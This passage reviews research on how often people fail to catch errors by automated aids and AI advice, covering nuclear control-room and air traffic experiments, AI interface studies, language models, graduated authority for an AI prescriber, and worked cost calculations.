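An earlier experiment measured performance both in routine work and after failures. According to Jamieson and Skraaning, people at a simulator belonging to the French utility EDF did routine work more efficiently with more automated procedures, but the degree of automation had no detectable effect on their performance after failures, their awareness or their workload. This supports the lumberjack effect's prediction of better routine performance, but not its prediction of worse performance after failures. However, the reported degrees of freedom (2 and 10) fit only six participants working in three conditions, so the experiment could easily have missed a substantial decline. Most participants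 were engineers rather than licensed operators, they worked alone, and they didn't have to use the procedure system.

### What the operators knew and what they felt

To measure awareness, the researchers asked operators after each scenario to rate how important eight plant readings had been, then compared the ratings with experts' answers. Wickens and colleagues objected that this partly measures general knowledge of the plant. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open or closed, which they would need to know to respond to a failure.

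General knowledge can't easily explain why scores rose with automation, though, because the same operators worked in all four conditions and knew the plant equally well in each. It could, however, make the measure less sensitive. A more serious problem is that the questions came at the end of each scenario. Crews may have worked out what had happened by then, so a good score doesn't show that they understood the situation when the valve stuck.

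Jamieson and Skraaning replied that the stuck valve mattered throughout each scenario, so operators were not trying to recall an isolated event. They also pointed out that no awareness measure is well validated for process control. Their questionnaire was based on an eye-tracking method whose scores had correlated with those of an established awareness test in two studies. Those correlations support the eye-tracking method, but they don't show that the questionnaire measures the same thing.

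They also accused their critics of a double standard, because the 2014 meta-analysis had accepted indirect measures of awareness. The accusation is fair, since the meta-analysis counted commission errors as a sign of poor awareness. But if the measures in both the nuclear study and the meta-analysis are poor, both are weak evidence about awareness.

The critics thought the operators' own ratings deserved more weight, because the questions dealt directly with problems of being out of the loop. One contributor to a later exchange argued that experts learn how much they can handle, so their unease may be an early sign of trouble that a short experiment can't reveal. Jamieson and Skraaning thought the ratings might reflect unfamiliar software or a dislike of automation. They also argued that the lumberjack effect concerns performance, not how people feel.

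The ratings are a good reason to look for a problem, but they can't show that one exists. In the second Berlin experiment, students' stated trust recovered after a failure while their checking hardly changed. Operators who dislike an aid may likewise handle its failures well, perhaps because disliking it keeps them alert.

### What eight crews can rule out

Wickens and colleagues also suspected that eight crews were too few. With eight crews, a comparison of two conditions has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if the average difference is at least about 1.2 times its standard deviation across crews. To have the same chance of detecting an effect of 0.46 standard deviations, the size of the delay that Griffiths and colleagues found among students, a study would need about 40 crews.

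Jamieson and Skraaning conceded that the original analysis might have been underpowered, but they maintained their sceptical conclusions in *The Harder They Fall* (2020), their reply to the critique. After adding data from two more scenarios, they again found no effect of automation on response time (p = 0.78) or task performance (p = 0.70). They put the power of this larger analysis at 0.94, but power depends on the size of the effect, and an analysis that would almost certainly detect a large effect may still miss a moderate one.

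They were right to reject calculating power from the observed result, because that only restates the p-value. A confidence interval for the difference between the lowest and highest degrees of automation would be more useful. A designer could reasonably ignore the effect if the interval excluded any delay longer than a few seconds, but if it included a delay of several minutes, the lack of significance would give little reason to dismiss it.

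Another difficulty is that every scenario included a stuck relief valve, so after the first one, crews may have expected another. In the Berlin experiment, students who had seen one wrong diagnosis were less likely to follow the next. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that crews did not simply learn the solution, because some never found it and the time others took to apply it varied widely. They had also randomised the order of the conditions. Randomisation keeps practice from systematically favouring one degree of automation, but later failures may still have surprised crews less than the first.

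A 2024 commentary in the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* proposed using Bayesian statistics to interpret such null results. Unlike a p-value above 0.05, a Bayes factor can distinguish evidence that automation has no effect from a lack of evidence either way, because it compares how probable the data are under two hypotheses. The commentary treated a factor above 3 as weak evidence and one above 10 as strong.

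The strength of the evidence for no effect depends on the size of the decline it is tested against and the number of crews. Suppose that eight crews performed exactly as well, on average, with the highest degree of automation as with the lowest. If the difference between conditions has a known standard deviation of 1 across crews, the Bayes factor for no effect over a decline of size d is exp(8d²/2). Against a decline of 1.2 standard deviations, the factor is over 300, which is extremely strong evidence. Against a decline of 0.46, it is only 2.3, too small to count even as weak evidence. With 40 crews, the factor against a decline of 0.46 would be about 69.

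So even a perfect null result from eight crews could rule out a very large effect but not a moderate one. Jamieson and Skraaning worried that Bayesian results depend on subjective prior beliefs, and the result of this calculation does depend heavily on the choice of alternative hypothesis. But to make that choice, researchers have to state how large an effect they expect, which neither side had done.

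### The case for treating complex work differently

The dispute began before the nuclear experiment. In their 2018 position paper, Jamieson and Skraaning had argued that complex systems differ from simple ones in kind, so findings from student tasks may not carry over to them. In a laboratory, an experimenter can give one group a diagnosis and another a recommendation, but a power plant has many automatic devices working at once, and it may be impossible to place the whole system on a single scale of automation.

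Experts had classified six realistic scenarios from a 1998 experiment by how automated they were. Jamieson and Skraaning tried to reproduce the classification from technical records. They measured how often controllers, protection systems and automatic programs acted, how long they ran and how much operators did by hand. The attempt went badly because they could justify almost any classification, depending on the formula they used.

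Jamieson and Skraaning cite a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration that describes a similar experience at several airlines, which wrote policies around defined levels of automation. The airlines later abandoned the levels because pilots can combine an autopilot, automatic throttle and other features in ways that don't fit a single order from less to more automated. This is a good argument against using degree of automation to predict performance in a whole cockpit or plant. It is a weaker argument against comparing two versions of one aid, such as the icing displays.

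Jamieson and Skraaning also relied on the four studies in the 2014 meta-analysis whose participants were not students. The rank correlations between automation and routine performance in these studies were −0.82, 0, 0 and +1, which form no pattern. But two of the studies were very small. One had six participants, all military personnel doing a task outside their expertise, and the other had three participants per condition, so there was little evidence about professionals, and these results can't show that they are immune to the lumberjack effect.

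A 2009 simulator experiment came closer to the highly automated plants that designers envision. The automation took a reactor from a cold start to half power while operators dealt with failures. Researchers searched the performance data, video and interviews for signs that operators had lost touch with the process, and experts examined 17 probable episodes. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that performance did not decline as expected. But the experiment was designed to explore a high level of automation, not to compare it with lower levels, so it can't show how performance changes with the degree of automation.

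In defense of the lumberjack effect, one of the 2024 commentaries cites a list of 26 automation-related aircraft accidents and incidents and attributes 58 percent of them to poor situation awareness or being out of the loop. The list shows that experienced crews have these problems, but it leaves out the flights on which crews caught the failure, so it can't be used to calculate an error rate or to tell whether that rate rises with automation.

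The same commentary argues that the lumberjack effect is a claim about probability, so a few contrary studies can't refute it. Jamieson and Skraaning reply that the effect's supporters present it as a general rule, so they should either demonstrate it in realistic work or state the conditions under which it holds. The second request is reasonable even if the effect is real, because a designer who knows only that more automation sometimes makes failures worse can't tell whether it will do so in a particular control room.

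Another reason to expect differences is that laboratory aids usually fail at random, so participants can learn only how often they fail. Professionals may learn that an aid is unreliable in heavy icing or after maintenance and check it more carefully then. This could lower h for familiar weaknesses but leave operators exposed to a failure they have never seen.

### Sorting failures by their cause

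Skraaning and Jamieson responded to the objection about the stuck valve by asking what an automation failure is. In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), they argued that both very narrow and very broad definitions weaken theories of how people respond to failures. The paper drew on three aviation safety events and proposed a classification, which Skraaning (2024), in *Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants*, reproduced in a talk:

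| Type | Examples |
|---|---|
| Elementary automation failure | A programming error produces wrong output, or the aid loses power |
| Systemic automation failure | A faulty sensor misleads the aid, or two automatic systems work against each other |
| Breakdown in human-automation interaction | The aid enters a hidden mode, or its design makes it look more capable than it is |
| Human or organisational slip or misconception | An operator sets up the aid wrongly or has had too little training |

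Automation causes the first three types of failure, while the last covers related problems that start with people or organisations. Skraaning notes that in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the automation worked as its designers intended but became uncontrollable when it received unreliable input. A definition limited to broken software or hardware would exclude those accidents.

The control-room aid from the opening example, which blamed a sound valve because a flow sensor had drifted, had a systemic failure. The case counts in calculating h whatever the cause, because the aid's answer was wrong. But the cause may affect how likely the operator is to catch the error. If a programming fault caused the wrong diagnosis, the flow reading would contradict it, but if the sensor has drifted, the reading will agree with the aid. Two aids could therefore be equally reliable and have equally careful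 users, yet differ in h because their errors have different causes.

If "automation failure" includes any system behaviour that surprises the operator, an operator's misunderstanding can count as both the failure and the human error that follows it. The rate of human error after automation failures would then be high partly by definition.

The journal published 15 commentaries on the paper, several of which called for a wider view. Cooke, in *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems*, places failures within a system of many people and machines. Chiou (2024), in *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, discusses how the concept of automation failure reaches its limits as the boundaries of the system expand. *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024) argues that human factors specialists should concentrate on how the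 interface conveys what the automation is doing, whether or not it has failed. van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024), in *Framing Automation and Human Error*, propose a complementary classification.

The most useful criticism for predicting errors was that nobody had shown that people respond differently to different types of failure. Skraaning and Jamieson agreed that this needed testing. There was little evidence to draw on. In a commentary on driving research that classified the failures used in past experiments, only two studies involved systemic failures. Most had tested hidden or unexpected mode changes, or had required drivers to take over.

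### When the aid itself errs in front of professionals

Taylor, Hildebrandt and colleagues (2018), in *Operator Response to Failure of a Computerized Procedure System*, had already examined the kind of failure that Wickens and colleagues wanted to see. In a 2016 pilot study at a training simulator, the procedure system lost its automatic evaluation of steps, lost track of the operator's place in the procedure or stopped working completely. A complete stoppage tests return-to-manual performance. A faulty evaluation could test h if the system told operators that a step was complete when it wasn't. The researchers meant the study to explore operators' responses and identify topics for later work, not to compare degrees of automation.

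More recent nuclear research has moved towards failures that are harder to see. Skraaning describes experiments in which operators work alone on a simulated small modular reactor. In an example scenario, the automation works towards its own goals without detecting a fault in the process, which hides the fault from the operator. The programme aims to measure how such failures affect performance and then to test ways of helping operators, and runs to 2026 on Skraaning's timeline. Testing operators alone makes the experiments easier to run, but it leaves out the colleagues who might catch an error in a real control room.

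Other studies address related questions. Schreck, Matthews and colleagues (2025) compared two levels of automation in a computer-based emergency procedure for a nuclear plant, with workload as the main outcome. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission ran three large experiments in which novices did common control-room tasks, then tested formerly licensed operators in a full-scope simulator. The operator tests further validated the earlier findings. Some results from novices can evidently carry over to trained operators, so Jamieson and Skraaning's warning should not be taken to mean that laboratory work is irrelevant. But agreement on common control-room tasks doesn't establish that novices and professionals are equally likely to follow an aid when it is wrong.

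The best evidence on that question comes from outside the nuclear industry. Wrong advice misled commercial pilots in the icing experiment and very experienced radiologists in the mammogram study. The results of Metzger and Parasuraman's 2005 experiment with 20 air traffic controllers are less clear. The controllers did better with a conflict-detection aid than without it when the aid worked. They tended to do worse with it when it was unreliable, but that difference was not significant (p = 0.14). The unreliable condition always came last, so practice may have hidden some of the harm.

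Professional training therefore does not reliably protect people from an aid's errors. There is much less evidence that a more automated aid misleads professionals more often. Of these three experiments, only the one on icing compared a diagnosis with a recommended action. A direct test in a control room would give different crews different degrees of automation, have the procedure system report that the stuck valve had closed, and record how many crews noticed that it was still open.

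## Experiments that vary the accuracy or authority of AI and automated advice

The nuclear experiments had too few participants to detect a moderate effect. Researchers at the University of Western Australia have tested much larger groups, mostly students, in simulations of maritime surveillance, air traffic control and uncrewed vehicle missions. Some of their experiments vary how often the aid is right, and others vary its authority, which ranges from pointing something out to acting on its own.

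### Advice that is right 65 or 90 percent of the time

In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023), 193 people chose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 120 missions. An aid called the Recommender compared the vehicles on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could spot them, adjusted the scores for hazards such as thunderstorms, and recommended one vehicle. It was 65 percent reliable for about half the participants and 90 percent reliable for the rest. Within each group, some participants saw how the Recommender had adjusted its scores, and the others saw only the final scores. Everyone learned after each mission whether the recommendation had been right.

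Among people who saw the adjustments, those with the 65 percent reliable aid followed 24 percent of its wrong recommendations, and those with the 90 percent reliable aid followed 35 percent. The published p-value for this difference in the conditional error rate, h, is 0.02, but that is one-tailed, and a two-tailed test gives about 0.04. Among people who saw only the final scores, h was 33 percent with the better aid and not significantly different with the poorer one. Across all participants, reliability had no significant effect on h (p = 0.11). This is weak evidence that people are more likely to follow a more reliable aid's errors, although Gegoff and colleagues cite an earlier experiment, with aids that were 70 and 90 percent reliable, that did find this effect.

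Even if the 11-point difference is real, the more reliable aid probably led to fewer wrong choices. The Recommender counted as unreliable on a mission whenever any of its information was wrong, even if it still recommended the better vehicle. If unreliable missions produced wrong recommendations equally often in both groups, people with the 90 percent reliable aid followed fewer than half as many wrong recommendations as people with the less reliable aid (0.10 × 0.35 compared with 0.35 × 0.24).

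That definition also leaves little data on h, because with the better aid at most 12 of a participant's 120 missions could include a wrong recommendation. The two groups read different instructions, which described one aid as "only reasonably reliable" and the other as highly reliable but not perfect. Some of the difference in h may come from these descriptions rather than from experience with the aid.

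Showing the adjustments helped people in other ways. They made correct decisions about 4.5 seconds faster, and they more often accepted a correct recommendation while also correctly judging whether the information behind it was accurate. But they caught no more of the wrong recommendations. Gegoff and colleagues suspect that people with the reliable aid did not examine the extra information closely. The experiment didn't record where people looked, so we can't tell who skipped that information and who misread it. It also had no proper unaided condition, so it can't show how many of these errors people would have made without the aid.

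### Aids whose reliability changes

Real aids can become less reliable when the weather changes or a sensor degrades. In *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024) reanalysed three experiments in which an aid's reliability changed without warning. The 260 students classified vessels into six types. They gave an answer and rated their confidence in it, then saw the aid's answer and accepted or rejected it. After learning whether each answer was right, they estimated the chance that the aid would be right next time.

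| Experiment | Reliability of the aid |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% or 60% for 40 vessels, then 75% for 80 |
| 2 | 75% throughout, or switching between 95% and 55% every 40 vessels |
| 3 | 90% for 40 vessels, then 70%, 50% or 30% for 40, then 90% for 80 |

On average, students' estimates of the aid's reliability moved towards the true value but never fully caught up with it. The aid's latest answers had a large effect on these estimates. Hutchinson, Strickland and colleagues (2022), in *Human behavioral response to fluctuating automation reliability*, found that a period of low reliability kept estimates down even after the aid had recovered. Students were more likely to accept advice when they thought the aid was more reliable than their own classification.

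These findings suggest that h depends on when an aid's errors occur as well as how many there are, although overall acceptance rates don't give a value for h. The delta rule, one of the learning models that Strickland and colleagues compare, shows how timing could matter. After each answer, the person's estimate of the aid's reliability moves a fixed fraction of the way towards 1 if the aid was right, or towards 0 if it was wrong.

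Suppose a student is 85 percent confident in their own answers and thinks the aid is 90 percent reliable, and that the fraction is one-tenth. One error lowers the estimate to 81 percent, so the student prefers their own answer. Three correct answers in a row raise it to 86 percent, and the student defers to the aid again. The student would probably reject a second error during those three answers but accept one that came 50 answers later. Someone who gave equal weight to the last 40 answers, 36 of them right, would lower their estimate only to 88 percent after an error and would keep deferring. An aid whose errors come in clusters could therefore have a lower h than an equally reliable aid whose errors are spread out, at least among people who react strongly to recent events.

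### Two AI accuracies with two kinds of confidence

*Adjust for Trust* (2025) gave people AI advice that varied in both accuracy and confidence. In a task called ARC, some participants had an AI that was right 71 percent of the time and well calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matched how often it was right. Others had an AI that was right 64 percent of the time and overconfident. If the second group followed more wrong advice, the AI's overconfidence could be the cause, and its effect could hide any extra caution that the lower accuracy produced.

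The study's measure of over-reliance also differs from h. Participants answered each question before seeing the advice, and over-reliance is the share of wrong recommendations they switched to when their first answer differed from the AI's. Suppose an AI gives 100 wrong answers, and a person had already chosen the same wrong answer in 30 cases and switches to it in 28 of the other 70. Over-reliance is then 40 percent, but h is at least 58 percent. Over-reliance is the better measure of how much the advice changed people's minds, while h better measures how many errors get past them.

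### Highlighting aircraft conflicts or resolving them

The Western Australia group has also varied the authority of the aid. In *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure*, Bowden, Gegoff and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people one or both of two aids in a simulated air traffic control task. One aid highlighted conflicts and near-misses between aircraft but left people to resolve the conflicts, while the other resolved conflicts itself. The automation failed once, and the researchers recorded whether participants noticed.

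| Aid | What failed | People who missed the failure, compared with automatic resolution alone |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic resolution | Resolution | – |
| Highlighting | Highlighting | 42 points more |
| Both | Resolution only | 8 points fewer |
| Both | Both | 15 points more |

The aid with less authority, which only highlighted aircraft, led to far more omission errors. If adding a working highlighter to automatic resolution lowered the miss rate by eight points, people missed the failure at least 8 percent of the time with automatic resolution alone, and so at least 50 percent of the time with highlighting alone. Bowden and colleagues suggest that people relied too much on the highlighting to direct their attention, much as people in the visual-search experiments followed a misleading cue. People whose aid resolved conflicts silently had no highlighted aircraft to draw their attention away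 from the rest of the traffic.

Bowden's experiment found a larger difference than Griffiths and colleagues did with a similar pair of aids, and in the opposite direction. Griffiths's students resolved about as many of the missed conflicts with either aid and were slower with automatic resolution. The results may differ because Griffiths's aids failed six times, which gave students a chance to learn that a conflict might not be highlighted, while Bowden's experiment included only one failure. Bowden's result is therefore probably a better guide to how people will respond to a very rare failure.

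Trust doesn't explain the results well either. Students in Griffiths and colleagues' study reported much more trust in the aid that resolved conflicts, but they did not miss significantly more of its failures. They were more likely to catch a conflict the aid had missed when their trust was above their own average, and less likely when their workload was above their own average. Asking how busy people felt would have predicted omissions in that task better than looking for signs of excessive trust.

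In Bowden's results, adding highlighting to an automatic resolver lowered the miss rate by eight points if the highlighting still worked when the resolver failed, and raised it by 15 points if both failed together. Adding it therefore reduces misses overall only if the highlighting keeps working in more than about 65 percent of the resolver's failures (15 ÷ 23). Two programs that use the same radar data might not meet that condition, because a bad reading could make both fail. The 65 percent figure is rough because, with 48 people in each group, eight points is only about four people.

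### AI that shows evidence, suggests answers or completes the task

Experiments on AI advice from 2025 and 2026 have mostly kept accuracy fixed and changed how the AI presents its output. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compared several interfaces for an AI that was right 75 percent of the time. The results for two of them, labelled C1 and C4, show how much h can change without people becoming better at spotting errors:

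| | C1 | C4 |
|---|---|---|
| Followed right advice | 67.8% | 77.4% |
| Followed wrong advice (h) | 56.2% | 64.6% |
| Difference | 11.6 points | 12.8 points |
| Joint accuracy, if overriding wrong advice gives the right answer | 62% | 67% |

People with C4 followed more advice of both kinds. The joint-accuracy identity implies that C4 gives better results when the AI is right more than about 47 percent of the time, if people respond in the same way. Both groups would still have done better by accepting every answer, which would have given 75 percent accuracy and an h of 1.

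*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) compared showing people the AI's top two answers with delegating subtasks. It used 122 low-confidence questions, 76 of which the AI had answered wrongly. When the AI was wrong, people shown two answers still adopted its suggestion 61 percent of the time. The paper takes this as a sign of over-reliance.

The suggestions don't seem to have made people less accurate, however. When the AI was wrong, people who adopted a suggestion were right in 22.0 percent of cases, perhaps because the second of the two answers was sometimes correct. Those who rejected it were right in 28.9 percent. Together these figures imply an accuracy of about 25 percent, and the paper reports that this group scored 5.3 points above the unaided level, a difference that was not significant. So h was about 0.75, but the questions were very hard, and people without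 the AI were wrong on them about 81 percent of the time.

Delegating subtasks kept accuracy close to the unaided level whether the AI was right or wrong. On the questions the AI got right, people did 25.1 points better with two suggested answers than with delegated subtasks. On the questions it got wrong, the two groups did not differ significantly, so delegation did not clearly offer better protection against the AI's errors.

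*AI Knows Best?* (2025) had tutors and online participants make decisions about tutoring, with or without AI labels, highlighting and written reasoning. On questions that the AI got wrong, seeing its suggestions led people to make more errors than a control group who answered without them. Highlighting made no notable difference. Expertise gave some protection, depending on how the AI presented its answer. The online participants followed more wrong suggestions than the tutors did when they saw labels alone or any form of highlighting, but not when they saw only written reasoning.

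None of these three experiments let the AI act, but *The Impact of AI Execution Autonomy on User Task Performance* (Qasemzadeh, 2026), a master's project, included a version that did. The 160 participants who started its exam-registration task either filled in the form themselves, edited a suggested solution, or accepted or rejected a configuration the system chose. People with either kind of help finished faster, made fewer errors and gave up less often.

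This is modest evidence about routine performance and little evidence about h. The system recorded an error when a registration broke its rules, so proposing valid registrations would reduce errors even if users paid no attention. Qasemzadeh also reports fewer interventions with more autonomy, but the project counted every edit to the form as an intervention, including the edits that people working by hand had to make to complete the task.

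### Accuracy and authority in the same experiment

No AI experiment described above tests each level of authority at each level of accuracy. *Investigating Automation Level and Automation Reliability in Hybrid Automation Systems* (2025), a three-page conference paper, considers how both factors affect performance. The closest precedent for testing how they affect human error after wrong output is still the targeting experiment by Rovira and colleagues.

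The missing combination matters because accuracy and authority could strengthen each other's effects. People may check a poor AI's work closely however much authority it has, but approve a good one's actions with little checking. In that case, giving more authority to an AI that is right 70 percent of the time would hardly change h, while giving it to one that is right 98 percent of the time would raise h much more. An experiment with only one accuracy level could therefore find a small or large effect of authority, depending on the level chosen.

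A crossed experiment would also have to show every group the same wrong answers. Otherwise, the more accurate AI's few errors might be harder or easier to spot than the less accurate AI's. Gegoff and colleagues took a step in this direction by keeping 90 of the 120 missions identical at both levels of reliability. The results on those missions alone were the same or stronger.

### What changes with language models

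A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, makes both factors harder to specify. Its accuracy varies with the type of question, so a single figure for r may describe almost none of the cases a person meets. *Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration* (Carter, Loft and Visser, 2024) shows the problem in a simpler case, a simulated periscope task in which 98 students used an aid to identify ships. The aid was right 50 percent of the time overall, but it was always right in clear weather, right half of the time in haze and always wrong in fog.

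With 32 images in each kind of weather, the aid made 16 errors in haze and 32 in fog. Someone who followed a random half of its advice would repeat about 24 of these 48 errors. Someone who followed it in clear weather and haze but never in fog would use the aid more often, yet repeat only 16 errors and take all of its correct advice.

The conditions under which a language model fails may be harder to see than fog, because the model can answer easy and hard questions in the same fluent style. If its errors also fall mainly on questions that people find difficult, h will be high even among people who check everything. *Transparent systems, opaque results* reports an experiment on avoiding ship collisions in which the aid erred more often when the ships' predicted paths made the safest turn harder to judge. The researchers chose this pattern because they considered it highly plausible for real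 automation. An experiment that spreads errors evenly over easy and hard cases may therefore underestimate h for a language model.

A language model's authority is also less fixed than that of older aids. Designers decided whether the icing displays showed the pilot where the ice was or recommended a response. In response to one request, a language model can name a likely skin condition, recommend a cream and, if someone has connected it to a pharmacy's system, order the cream. The same user may later ask it only for a diagnosis.

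Each added step is another chance for the answer to be wrong. Suppose the model's diagnosis is right 95 percent of the time, its treatment is right in 95 percent of the cases it diagnoses correctly, and it enters 99 percent of those orders correctly. The complete answer is then right about 89 percent of the time. Giving the model more to do makes what the person must approve less reliable, although the model itself is no worse. A researcher who compared h for the diagnosis with h for the complete answer would unintentionally be changing both accuracy and authority.

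People may also catch errors in one part of an answer much more often than in another. A pharmacist might notice an impossible dose at once but have no way of knowing that the diagnosis was wrong. An experiment with such a system would need to record h separately for each part.

### Authority that grows with a record of success

A regulator could tie an AI's authority to its record. Suppose that a pilot programme lets an AI issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments, which limits the harm that a wrong prescription could do, and physicians' oversight loosens in three steps:

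| Patients | What the physician does | What happens to an error that the physician would recognise |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription | The physician stops it |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews decisions afterwards | The patient may already have the treatment |
| After that | Checks a weekly sample | It goes unnoticed unless it is in the sample |

For the first 100 patients in the pilot, the AI recommends and a person decides. After that, the AI acts, and the physician can only correct its mistakes afterward. A physician who is equally careful throughout will therefore prevent fewer errors later in the pilot.

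The record that justifies each step also depends on the physician's own h, because an error that the physician overlooks looks like a success. A clean record might therefore mean that the AI is accurate or that the physician has stopped looking closely. If the AI's prescriptions are wrong 4 percent of the time, a physician who recognised every error would have a less than 2 percent chance of seeing a clean record over the first 100 patients, while one who overlooked 80 percent of the errors would have about a 45 percent chance.

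Mixing a few deliberately wrong prescriptions into the first 100, with a safeguard to keep them from reaching patients, would help show whether a clean record means that the AI is accurate or that the physician is missing its errors. If the physician caught nearly all of the wrong prescriptions, a clean record would be good evidence of accuracy. Without a test of this kind, the pilot can't provide a value for h at any step. And because the AI gains authority only after its record has grown, a later rise in overlooked errors could come from its greater authority or from physicians' greater confidence in it.

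## Using reliability and degree of automation to estimate human error

An organisation that is choosing an aid usually has a figure for how often the aid is right, but none for how often its own staff would miss the aid's errors. It can still work out how high the second figure, the conditional error rate h, would have to be to change the decision. In N cases, an aid with reliability r makes N(1 − r) errors, and people fail to catch a share h of them:

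uncaught failures = N(1 − r)h

### Whether a more reliable aid lets fewer errors through

Suppose a new version of an aid raises reliability from 90 to 99 percent, and people check it so much less that h, the share of its errors they fail to catch, doubles from 0.30 to 0.60. In 1,000 cases, the old version makes 100 errors, and people fail to catch 30 of them. The new version makes 10, and people fail to catch 6.

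The total rises only if h grows by a larger factor than the aid's error rate shrinks. In this example the error rate shrinks tenfold, and h can't grow tenfold from 0.30 because it can't exceed 1. If the error rate shrank less, a smaller rise in h would be enough to increase the total. The table shows how high h could go before the new version let through more than the old version's 30 errors.

| New reliability | Aid's errors per 1,000 cases | Value of h above which more errors get through |
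|---|---|---|
| 92% | 80 | 0.38 |
| 95% | 50 | 0.60 |
| 97% | 30 | None |
| 99% | 10 | None |

Improving the aid's reliability to 92 percent could lead to more errors if people became only slightly less careful, but improving it to 97 percent couldn't, even if they stopped checking altogether.

In experiments, raising an aid's reliability has sometimes reduced and sometimes increased the errors that get through. In the test of alarms on either side of the 70 percent threshold, participants missed fewer malfunctions with the most reliable alarm than with the least reliable one. In Schuler's experiment, more errors per alert got through when positive predictive value (PPV) rose from 18 to 57 percent.

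An aid that raises alerts needs separate calculations for false alerts and missed faults. Halving the false alerts of the control-room aid in the opening example would raise its reliability from 95 to about 97.5 percent, but it would still miss five faults. If operators then trusted it more when it raised no alert, and h for missed faults rose from 0.40 to 0.80, the number of faults that nobody noticed would double from two to four.

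The number of cases may change too. If a hospital liked the 99 percent reliable version enough to use it for 5,000 cases instead of 1,000, 30 errors would get through again. Whether patients would be worse off depends on how many errors staff had been making in the other 4,000 cases.

### When a recommendation costs more than it saves

Changing the degree of automation affects both h and e, the rate at which people err when the aid is right. Suppose an aid is 95 percent reliable whether it only diagnoses a problem or also recommends a response. Adding the recommendation cuts e from 0.10 to 0.02 but raises h from 0.40 to 0.60. These numbers are hypothetical.

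| Errors per 1,000 cases | Diagnosis only | Diagnosis and recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| While the aid is right | 95 | 19 |
| While the aid is wrong | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 115 | 49 |

The recommendation prevents 76 routine errors and adds ten uncaught failures. It is the worse choice only if an uncaught failure costs more than about 7.6 times as much as a routine error. In general, the cost ratio at which the two aids are equally good is:

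r × (reduction in e) / [(1 − r) × (increase in h)]

An uncaught failure could well do more harm than an error a person makes when the aid is right. A person who accepts wrong advice agrees with the aid, so nothing on the screen indicates a problem. If the person errs when the aid is right, the two disagree, and a colleague may notice the discrepancy.

With the same changes in e and h, the critical cost ratio rises from about 0.9 at 70 percent reliability to 3.6 at 90 percent and 40 at 99 percent. If an uncaught failure costs five times as much as a routine error, the recommendation is a poor choice at 90 percent reliability but a good one at 95 percent.

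It depends just as much on the increase in h, which experiments have measured least well. The life-support simulation could not rule out an increase of 28 points, which would lower the critical ratio in the example from 7.6 to 5.4. Its results are also consistent with a decrease, which would make the recommendation better however harmful an uncaught failure was.

Breakdowns lead to additional errors. Suppose that for every 1,000 aided cases, people must also handle 20 alone because the aid is down, and that being used to recommendations raises their error rate in those cases from 15 to 25 percent. That adds two errors. If each is as serious as an uncaught failure, the critical ratio falls from 7.6 to 6.3.

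### Why a published value of h may not apply

Many experiments give each participant only one failure, to keep it surprising. In the talk for NASA, Wickens described an experiment in which people steered a simulated robotic arm. The guidance was right during several hours of practice and six trials, then wrong on the seventh. This design measures the share of people who err on one occasion, not how often each person errs. As with the average response rates to alarms, an error rate of 40 percent could mean that everyone errs four times in ten or that four people in ten always err. Asking the same person to look again would help in the first case but not in the second.

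Exposing each person to several failures of the aid can separate these possibilities. *Automation*, a report on decision aids, includes a two-person crew study that counted how many participants made each number of commission errors, from zero to six.

The first failure is also harder to catch than later ones. Suppose people follow 60 percent of first wrong outputs but only 20 percent of later ones. A 99 percent reliable aid makes ten errors in 1,000 cases. If ten people see one error each, they follow six on average. If one person sees all ten, that person follows only about 2.4 (0.6 + 9 × 0.2). A value of h from a single-failure experiment therefore suits an aid that each user will rarely see fail, but probably overstates human error with an aid that fails every week.

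Some of the errors in h would have happened without the aid. In another experiment in *Automation*, people with an 88 percent reliable aid were right 65 percent of the time on six events that the aid got wrong, while people without the aid were right on the same events 97 percent of the time. So h was 0.35, and the aid accounted for about 0.32 of it. An analyst would use 0.35 to estimate the number of bad outcomes and 0.32 to estimate how many of them the aid causes. The two figures are close because the events were easy.

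Across all events in the same experiment, people with the aid were right 88.7 percent of the time, compared with 83.7 percent for people without it. Removing the aid to prevent the errors it caused would have lowered overall accuracy.

Comparing h at two levels of reliability is also difficult because people see more failures when an aid is less reliable. An 80 percent reliable aid makes its second error after about ten cases on average, and a 95 percent reliable aid after about 40. An experimenter can compare people who have seen equally many failures or people who have used the aid for equally long, but not both. This problem hardly matters if an analyst's staff will use the aid for about as long as the participants did, since they will learn from its failures in the same way, but it matters a great deal if the experiment lasted an hour and the staff will use the aid for years.

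Small samples make the estimates imprecise. Estimating an h of 0.40 to within ten percentage points, with 95 percent confidence, takes about 92 people if each person encounters one failure. The interval for the diagnostic aid in the life-support simulation was 21 to 67 percent. If an aid made 50 errors in 1,000 cases, people would fail to catch between about 10 and 34 of them at those rates.

The value also depends on what counts as an error. Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra, in *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Human Reliability Data (IDHEAS-DATA)*, a draft database for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), include Sarter and Schroeder's icing experiment. One entry uses early buffeting of the aircraft as the measure of error:

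| | Early buffeting, from the NRC database | Stalls, from Bragg and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| No display | 20.6% | 30.0% |
| Display right | 7.9% | 18.1% |
| Display wrong | 73.6% | 88.9% |
| Increase over no display when wrong | 53 points | 59 points |

The same experiment thus gives an h of 0.74 or 0.89, depending on the measure. An analyst could find both values in the database, which elsewhere gives 0.89 as the highest error rate for the same pilots. Subtracting the unaided rate brings the two measures closer together, which is another reason to subtract it.

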